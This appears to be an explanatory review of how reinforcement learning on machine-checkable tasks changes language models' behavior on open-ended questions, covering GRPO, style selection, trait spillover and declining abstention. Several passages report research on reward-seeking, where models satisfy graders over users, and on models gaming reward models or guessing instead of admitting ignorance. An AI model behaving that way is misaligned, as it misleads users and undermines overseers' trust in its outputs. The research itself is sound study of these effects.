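# How training only on machine-checkable tasks affects what AI models do on open-ended and value-laden questions

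## What does it mean to train a model only on tasks a machine can check?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on tasks where a computer program can check whether an answer is right. The model attempts a problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Most of the tasks come from mathematics and programming, because a program can compare a number with a known answer or run code to see whether it works. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method's name. A year later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the "de facto new major stage" in making language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

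People also ask these models for advice, essays, moral judgments and facts the models may not have, and no program can reliably score the responses. Training on checkable tasks might still improve or worsen those responses. To find out, we need to know what this training does to a model, what other training the model receives, and which comparisons can separate their effects.

### One training step

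A checker is a program that scores answers automatically. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert gives the example of a model that has to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its reasoning (the chain of thought) and puts its final answer in a box. A short search routine extracts the number from the box, and the checker gives a score of 1 if the number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs the developer knows. Neither checker evaluates the reasoning that came before the answer.

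Suppose the model writes eight answers to the prime-number question. Three end in 77. Of the other five, some leave out 19 and arrive at 58, and some count 1 as a prime and arrive at 78. The rewards are three ones and five zeros, with an average of 0.375. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with its own group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first major reasoning model, gives the formula:

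$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $A_i$ is its "advantage", and $G$ is the number of answers (eight in this case). The standard deviation of the eight rewards is about 0.48, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The training algorithm then makes the words of the three correct answers slightly more probable and the words of the five wrong ones slightly less probable. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or a digression.

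Because the scoring is relative, a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65; if seven had passed, each would have received only +0.38. The absolute size of the reward does not affect the advantages. Some systems give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, and the eight advantages come out the same.

When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on an open training system, found that groups with only correct answers become more common as the model improves, which leaves less to learn from in each batch. The system therefore discards problems that the model always solves or never solves, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems the model solves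 some of the time.

To restrain updates, GRPO clips the change in any word's probability within a single step and usually adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting behavior. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty, while the DAPO team removed it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

DeepSeek repeated this step 10,400 times to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that preceded R1. Each step used 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each, for about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

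### The other stages of training

RLVR normally comes late in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the stages that developers had settled on before RLVR. In pretraining, the model picks up language and general knowledge by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses, often written by people. In preference training, it learns from people's comparisons of responses, because people find it easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

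Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The human judge preferred the longer answer. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each response a number $r$ such that the probability of a judge preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any difference into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with high numbers more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is the best-known form of preference training. Its reward reflects the judge's preference for a caveat along with everything else in the response, while a checker for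 the same question would score only the name.

Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's manual, that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model form, preference training teaches it taste using scores from a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) teaches it judgment using scores from a program.

A few research models were trained only on checkable tasks after pretraining. The most prominent is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RLVR directly to a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning and no human preferences. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The DAPO model is another example, and its developers trained it on mathematics alone. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's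 models, so R1-Zero may have started with traces of OpenAI's fine-tuning and preference training.

Commercial models are trained only partly on machine-checkable tasks. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing, so for R1 DeepSeek added fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker NVIDIA trained its model on many checkable environments at once, then on software engineering, and finally with RLHF. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes checkers for tasks that are easy to verify and, for the rest, an AI judge that scores responses using written rubrics. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialist models into one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar sequence of fine-tuning, RLVR, specialist training and merging. RLVR is therefore only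 one of several possible causes when a commercial model behaves oddly on an open-ended question.

### Tasks without a checker

Here, a task is unverifiable if no checker for it is both reliable and takes few resources to run. Tasks can be unverifiable for quite different reasons.

Some tasks have better and worse answers, but judging them is slow or expensive. An experienced investor could probably tell whether a business plan is sound, but the investor's time is expensive, and market results take years and depend a good deal on luck. Most long writing is also hard to judge. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that AI judges work well for answers of a phrase or a sentence and poorly for long-form writing. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps the model began to produce responses that scored well with the reward model without being better.

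Other questions leave out a fact needed to answer them. If a train leaves at 9:15 and travels at 60 miles an hour, nobody can say when it arrives without knowing the distance. The right response is to abstain, either by saying that a fact is missing or by asking for it. A developer could write a checker for this by marking such questions as unanswerable in advance, but ordinary training sets seldom contain them. In the DAPO set, for example, each of the roughly 17,000 problems has an integer answer. When the original answer was an awkward expression, the developers had a language model rewrite the question so that the answer would be an integer.

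Reasonable people disagree on some questions, such as whether a woman should give up her career to look after a father with dementia. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what she owes him and herself, so an answer key would record only its author's opinion. More expert time would not settle the question, though it might for the business plan, and "I don't know" is not obviously the right response either.

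A machine can often check only part of a task. Lambert and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Such a program can count an essay's paragraphs, but the count doesn't show whether they are worth reading.

### Ability and disposition

A model that never outputs "I don't know" may be unable to detect the limits of its knowledge, or it may detect them and answer anyway. The first explanation is about ability (what a model can do), and the second is about disposition (what it tends to do when it could respond in several ways). Researchers test ability by asking for the behavior directly or giving the model many attempts, and they test disposition by asking an ordinary question and observing the response.

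*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two models on a set of factual questions. Both have 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The conventional model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning, left 63. On the questions that both attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%. The reasoning model answered many more questions, but it showed no more knowledge on the ones both attempted.

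RLVR may largely change a model's disposition, making it do more often what it could already do occasionally, though researchers dispute this. Tu and colleagues review studies in which the performance gap between a model before and after RLVR shrinks when both versions get the same large number of attempts. In other studies they review, models trained for longer or with different rewards produced solutions that repeated sampling from the original model did not. Both results are consistent with the training step described above. It can reinforce only answers that the model has already written at least once, but many small reinforcements may add up to something the original model would practically never have written.

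### What each kind of study can show

The easiest way to look for side effects is to compare released models, such as a company's reasoning model and its conventional one. These comparisons cover the systems people use, but they are weak evidence about causes because the two models usually differ in much more than RLVR. The choice of comparison matters even among DeepSeek's models, which were all built from the same pretrained base. On IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, the conventional model V3 scored 86.1 and R1 scored 83.3, which suggests a small loss. The pretrained base scored 58.6 and R1-Zero scored 46.6, which suggests a larger one. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero, but it had also gone through fine-tuning and preference training.

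A second design compares successive checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved between training stages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores for three intermediate versions of R1. The last column shows scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to rate responses to open-ended requests.

| Version | Training added | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (separate run) | RLVR only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
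| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | RLVR, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Checkers and preference-based rewards together | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The RLVR stage between Dev1 and Dev2 raised the mathematics score by 15 points but barely changed instruction following. Performance on open-ended requests improved most at the end, when the reward began to include preferences.

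Comparing checkpoints can also show that a decline came mostly from a stage other than RLVR. The smallest Tülu 3 model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 after fine-tuning to 85.5 at the end of training, but 5.9 of those 7.6 points were lost during preference training, before RLVR began. The weakness of the design is that each stage starts from the model that earlier stages produced. RLVR might affect a model without preference training differently, and a later stage can hide an effect without removing its cause.

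Controlled training runs give the best evidence about causes. Researchers start several runs from one model and vary a single thing, such as the reward or the data. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) does this with five runs that share a base model and training recipe but each use a different dataset. Each dataset has its own grader, so a difference between runs may come from the data or the grader. Controlled experiments usually use small models because few academic groups can afford to train a large model many times, and small models may not respond as large ones do. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve mathematics performance in models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but it did so substantially in models with 32 billion or more.

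Many of the "reasoning models" in published studies are distilled models, which learned by imitating another model's outputs and had no RLVR themselves. This complicates all three designs. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1-Distill family by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward. Researchers have good reason to like these models, which are free to download and small enough to run cheaply. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they also outperformed the smaller models DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

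A distilled model shows the influence of RLVR only indirectly, because it learns by copying R1's finished responses. Those responses also reflect R1's fine-tuning and preference training, and the copying can have effects of its own. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model left 76 questions unanswered, close to the 63 left by the model trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation alone produced nearly all of the change. The distinction between distilled and RLVR-trained models is even less clear in the newest commercial models. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3.5 Super both end their training by learning from specialist teachers, which passes on some of RLVR's effects on those teachers.

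## Why would a reward for correct answers change behavior it never scores?

A checker evaluates only the final answer, but each training step also changes the probability of every word before it. If a model's correct responses tend to be terse, confident or full of second thoughts, training makes those habits more common too. Simple algebra shows how large this effect should be on the training problems, but not on other questions, such as requests for advice. Predictions for those questions range from almost no change to new habits that appear everywhere.

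### The optimum for a single prompt

Take a prompt $x$, and let $V(y)$ be 1 if the response $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ before training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability afterward. RLVR with a KL penalty tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[V(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

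The first term is the model's accuracy on the prompt. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model gives more responses that used to be improbable. The number $\beta$ sets how much accuracy the model must gain to offset a given move away from its starting behavior.

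The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

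So the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response, relative to every wrong one, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$. All correct responses get the same factor, whether elegant or clumsy, polite or rude, so two that were equally probable before training are still equally probable at the optimum.

### How some styles gain on others

Training can make a style more or less common even if the reward never scores it, because some styles lead to correct answers more often. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a "style competence filter". The paper developed the idea to explain why RLVR-trained models respond less to instructions to play a character, but it applies to any habit that affects accuracy.

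In their account, a model first settles on a style $s$, which covers things like tone, vocabulary and formatting, and then reasons in that style. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of responses in style $s$ that were correct before training. At the optimum, that fraction carries the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and the remaining $1-\mu$ carries a factor of 1. The style as a whole therefore gets the weighted average of the two, $\mu e^{1/\beta} + (1 - \mu)$, and its new share is

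$$\pi^*(s \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\left[1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu(s,x)\right]$$

Suppose a model uses two styles equally often on some problem. In the decisive style, it picks a method, carries it through, and is right 60% of the time. In the exploratory style, it tries several approaches, comments on their weaknesses, and is right 30% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, the bracket is 4.83 for the decisive style and 2.92 for the exploratory one, so the decisive style's share rises to $4.83/(4.83+2.92)$, or about 62%.

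| $\beta$ | Factor for a correct response | Share of decisive style | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 57% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 62% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 67% | 100% |

The model goes from being wrong more often than right to being always right, yet it still uses the exploratory style a third of the time. The remaining exploratory responses are the 30% that were already right. The filter can change the ratio between two styles by at most the ratio of their success rates, which is 2 here, no matter how weak the penalty is. If both styles were right equally often, their shares would not change, so a model can keep an unscored habit, such as courtesy, as long as the habit doesn't affect accuracy. Only a style that never produces a correct answer disappears as $\beta$ approaches zero. Abstention is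 such a style if every training problem has an answer.

I made the decisive style more successful only for illustration. On hard competition problems, trying several approaches may well succeed more often, and the filter would then favor exploration. Which style the filter favors depends on the problems in the training set.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are more closely linked in real responses than in their formula. A model that stops commenting on weaknesses may also stop detecting them, which would change its success rate in that style.

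### Why a real run may go further

The optimum tilts the mix of styles without eliminating the weaker one. There are several reasons to expect a larger shift in practice.

One is that developers often use a very weak KL penalty, as DeepSeek did, or none, as the DAPO team did. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best mix in the example approaches 67% decisive and 33% exploratory. At exactly zero, though, every model that always answers correctly gets the same score, whether it explores a third of the time or never. The mix then depends on the path training happens to take, since the objective no longer determines it.

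The formula also assumes that training can raise the right answers and lower the wrong ones separately for each problem. Real training can rarely be this precise, because a model has to answer problems it has not seen, and on many of them it cannot tell which of its attempts is right. In the extreme case, the model can change how often it uses each style but cannot become more accurate within either. The success rates stay at 60% and 30%, and the best share for a style is now proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{\mu/\beta}$. The decisive style's share is 65% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 95% at $\beta = 0.1$, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ approaches zero. A model that cannot improve the weaker style can gain accuracy only by using it less. Actual training probably falls between the two cases, since models do become more accurate, but not perfectly accurate.

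Small samples make the problem worse. If the exploratory style has fallen to 5% of responses and is right 30% of the time, a group of eight responses has an 89% chance of containing no correct exploratory one. Training then reinforces only the correct decisive responses, and because probabilities must sum to one, the exploratory style becomes slightly less likely. With few samples, one of two equally successful styles could even replace the other by chance.

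As this goes on, the model's entropy falls, meaning it concentrates probability on fewer responses. Its samples become more alike, and rare styles appear even less often. A post about work at the research group Geodesic, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. The choice of algorithm also affects diversity. According to work by Zhu and colleagues, reviewed in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), raising the probability of correct responses reduces diversity, while lowering the probability of wrong ones preserves it.

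### A habit that spread without a reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a more general rule that doesn't depend on reaching an optimum. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ is 1, because the probabilities sum to one both times. The change in the average level of the trait is therefore

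$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if the responses that gain probability tend to have it, even if they gained probability for another reason. In the example above, the decisive style's rise from 50% to 62% equals the covariance between having that style and the relative gain in probability. George Price derived the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. Soubki and colleagues compare unscored traits to the floppy ears and spotted coats that appeared in silver foxes bred only for tameness.

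They then trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the right answer. In separate runs, the hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a control run had no hints. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question.

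Soubki and colleagues tested the models on 512 questions, showing each question twice with two different wrong hints. If the hints had been correct at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint. In the runs with 10% or 25% hint accuracy, and in the run without hints, changing the hint made almost no difference to the model's answers. The checker never rewarded agreement itself, but with four options a guess is right a quarter of the time, so following the hints earned more reward than guessing only in the runs where the model learned to follow them.

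The equation is an identity that takes the change in probabilities as given, so the close match between its predictions and the measured changes (within 0.033) is less impressive than it sounds. As Soubki and colleagues note, the equation accounts for a change after the fact and cannot forecast one. The behavior itself is more important evidence, because it shows that a reward for correctness alone can teach a model to defer to bad suggestions.

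The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward. This works for hint-following, because a program can count how often the model follows a hint. It is harder to apply to traits such as shallow advice, for which nobody has a reliable score.

### What happens on prompts outside the training set?

The hint experiment trained and tested models on arithmetic questions, so it shows only that a habit can carry over to new problems of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the habit would carry over to a conversation about a career or a sick parent, and we can't determine that from the optimum or the style filter either.

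Both describe the best distribution of responses to a prompt that appears in training. The objective contains no term for any other prompt, so it neither rewards nor penalizes a change in the model's advice about a sick parent. The usual KL penalty doesn't protect that advice either, because it measures the model's movement only on the training prompts.

Soubki and colleagues also ran a simulation that stored a separate list of probabilities for each of 512 prompts, so updating one list left the others unchanged. Training a model built this way on mathematics would not change its advice. A language model computes all its responses with the same parameters (its weights), so any effect of mathematics training on its advice has to come through those weights.

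For one small update, it is possible to write down the spillover. Suppose training samples responses $y_i$ to prompts $x_i$ with advantages $A_i$, and moves the parameters $\theta$ by a step of size $\eta$. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, the log-probability of some other response $y'$ to an unrelated prompt $x'$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \ln \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i A_i \left\langle \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y_i \mid x_i),\ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(y' \mid x') \right\rangle$$

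Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make a response more probable. The inner product, written with angle brackets, measures how much two of these directions overlap. If the parameters that make a model commit to one answer in algebra also make it commit to one answer in advice, rewarding the habit in algebra will increase it in advice, but if the two behaviors depend on separate parameters, the advice won't change. The overlap can also be negative, so that rewarding one behavior reduces the other. Positive overlap can spread useful habits, such as rechecking a claim, as easily as harmful ones.

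How much checkable and open-ended tasks overlap inside a model depends on pretraining and the earlier stages of training, so researchers have to measure it. The overlap is plausibly large, because language models reuse much of their internal machinery across topics, and a single change that helps with thousands of different problems is likely to be fairly general. If so, a model that learns from mathematics that every question has one short, definite answer will tend to treat moral questions the same way. One argument against a large overlap is that RLVR seems to change models very little.

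### Reasons to expect little change

Imitation can train a model to give responses it would almost never have written. In RLVR, the model learns from its own responses, which were already reasonably probable. In the two-style example, the model begins with 45% accuracy. If it becomes always right while keeping the proportions among its correct responses, its KL divergence from its starting behavior is $-\ln 0.45$, or 0.80, the smallest possible for a perfectly accurate model. The divergence would be 1.20 if it were always right in the decisive style and 1.90 if it were always right in the exploratory style. By comparison, copying a teacher whose solutions the model would have written once in a million attempts would produce a divergence of about 13.8.

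*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) builds on this idea by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting of old abilities. The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. Fine-tuning on examples chosen to keep that divergence small also caused little forgetting. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far training moves the model, and reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original model.

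In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that RLVR usually operates in a "lazy regime", adapting a model without substantially changing its internal representations. They cite earlier findings that most parameters barely change during RLVR. To study this in a controlled setting, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then applied GRPO. The more uneven the initial training, the fewer parameters changed during reinforcement learning and the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. In language models, they found that a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters often reproduced the trained model's behavior well.

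Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school arithmetic. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted errors in its reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of error at every checkpoint, with no clear trend. Another classifier, used to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 on the final answer but little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

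This result comes from one small model with a modest gain, and the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps. Soubki and colleagues tracked internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during RLVR and found that most of the change happened within the first three to five updates. A comparison that starts at step 200 would miss such an early change.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports similar internal changes across several models. The changes were small, gradual, and concentrated in features near the model's output that control formatting. Adjusting those features directly, without any reinforcement learning, recovered about 80% of the gain from RLVR.

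These findings are good evidence that RLVR often leaves a model's knowledge and internal concepts largely in place, but weaker evidence that it leaves the model's dispositions unchanged. A model that can already write both careful and blunt answers needs only a small adjustment to switch between them, and one might expect to find that adjustment near the output. Spillover is also possible in the lazy regime. If the straight-line approximation holds for an entire run, the overlap between gradients at the start determines what happens on other prompts, and that overlap could be large.

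Longer training can also move a model out of this regime. Nguyen and colleagues found that extended training on hard problems made models lose the ability to solve easy ones, probably because it moved them far from their initial representations. After its long run, for example, R1-Zero was worse than its pretrained base at following precise instructions. Results from short runs with a strong KL penalty may therefore be weak evidence about the models trained most heavily with RLVR.

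### Why the variety of tasks may matter

A model trained only on algebra can succeed with habits that work only in algebra. Developers now train on many kinds of checkable tasks at once, which may favor habits that work across them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments.

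Suppose a training run contains 10,000 opportunities to reinforce a successful strategy. If they all come from one environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general strategy can each be reinforced up to 10,000 times. If they are split equally among 50 environments, each specific trick can be reinforced at most 200 times, while the general strategy can still be reinforced up to 10,000 times. The general strategy can then become more common than the tricks, even if it starts out rarer or works slightly less well in any one environment.

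Some general strategies are welcome, such as reading the instructions twice. But Apollo Research is concerned about another, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that, whether or not it is what the user wants. *Physics of RL* explores this possibility in a toy model. The less probable reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it took over. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

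If this is right, experiments that train small models only on mathematics could underestimate the spillover in commercial models, which train for longer and in many environments. Adding more kinds of checkable tasks would also not be a straightforward fix for narrow training, because the added tasks might discourage habits that suit only mathematics while strengthening the habit of looking for whatever a grader will accept.

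Direct tests of reward-seeking have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The two models and their training differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether the variety of training environments matters. A better test would train some copies of one model on a single environment and others on many, give them all the same number of updates, and compare their responses to questions that were in neither group's training.

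## Do models stop saying that they do not know?

Abstention is a good test of whether RLVR changes behavior outside its training problems, because the usual reward discourages it. In experiments on small models, RLVR almost eliminated abstention, even on questions that have no answer. Abstention fell much less in some other models, and developers can reverse the decline by changing the training problems or the reward.

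### When guessing pays

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Any guess that could be right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Now suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and abstaining still earns 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

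$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and the 5% guess now loses 0.90 on average. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

The penalty also reverses the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose a model abstains in four of its eight responses to a hard question and guesses in the other four, and one guess is right. Without a penalty, the right guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other response gets −0.38. The advantages total +1.51 for the guesses and −1.51 for the abstentions, so the update favors guessing. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the right guess gets +1.89, each wrong guess gets −1.13, and each abstention gets +0.38. The totals switch signs, and the update favors abstaining. This works only if the checker recognizes abstentions. If it also gives "I don't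 know" −1, the advantages are the same as without a penalty.

Most benchmarks also score both abstentions and wrong answers as zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A developer who picks the model version with the best benchmark scores will therefore favor guessing, whatever the training reward was.

### A small loss in the RLVR stage

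The payoff explains why a model would guess on hard problems that have answers, but not what it will do when someone asks for the right dose of a drug for a dog without giving the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions of this sort. Some lack a necessary fact, some have no known answer ("Which country will host 2050 Olympics?"), and others depend on opinion, recent events or a false premise. An AI judge decided whether each response abstained, counting a clear caveat or a request for clarification as abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

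In the best-known result, two reasoning models abstained on fewer of the questions where they should have than their conventional counterparts did, by an average of 24 percentage points. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained on 46% of these questions, compared with 66% for the conventional model it was built from. The 32-billion-parameter s1.1 abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for its conventional counterpart. However, both reasoning models are distilled, so the comparison measures the effect of imitating reasoning text and not of RLVR directly.

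Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training, which isolates the effect of RLVR much better. The table shows averages across all the datasets.

| Stage | Abstention, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Abstention, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
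| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

RLVR lowered abstention by two points in one model and one point in the other, just after preference training had raised it by ten. Chance could account for drops this small, since there was only one training run for each model size and the judge was imperfect. But this RLVR stage also barely changed accuracy, and longer training might have had a larger effect on both abstention and accuracy.

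The Tülu 3 fine-tuning data included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. AbstentionBench uses other questions from the same collection, so the Tülu models probably score better on abstaining than they would on unfamiliar questions. This overlap doesn't easily explain the drop in the last stage, since the models had seen the CoCoNot examples before both of the last two measurements. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions.

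Tu and colleagues reviewed counts of unanswered factual questions from *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which also reports the same pattern in smaller models. Among the 14-billion-parameter models, the conventional one left 1,136 questions unanswered, the distilled one 102, and a version with further reinforcement learning 103. But R1, the distilled model's teacher, left only 81 unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek's conventional V3, so the drop in unanswered questions may have begun with R1's own RLVR training.

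OpenAI's o1, an early commercial reasoning model, is an exception to the pattern of large losses. It abstained on 66% of the AbstentionBench questions that called for it, close to the 69% for OpenAI's conventional GPT-4o. Changing how much o1 reasoned had no consistent effect. On incomplete science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at the low reasoning setting, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On grade-school arithmetic, it abstained about 95% of the time at every setting. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o1's training to show why it avoided a large loss.

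### A large loss in a controlled experiment

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that RLVR itself can make models much less likely to say that they do not know. The researchers trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Before and after training, they gave the models unanswerable questions and told each model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

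Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. The other three models refused 0% or 1% after training. In the worst cases, refusals fell by more than 80%.

Song and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini created by altering ordinary problems. For example, it changed a question about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 into one about subsets of "some positive integers". The model being trained received a reward of 1 for solving an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

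| Model | Refusals after ordinary RLVR | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

These figures are for the same word problems. After the change, the three larger models refused more often than they had originally, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had refused only 30% before any of this training. The smallest model did not refuse regularly until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture.

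The repair usually lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school arithmetic, and the four models lost between 3 and 10 points on a 2023 mathematics competition. On a broader set of 500 problems, three of the four did no worse than before.

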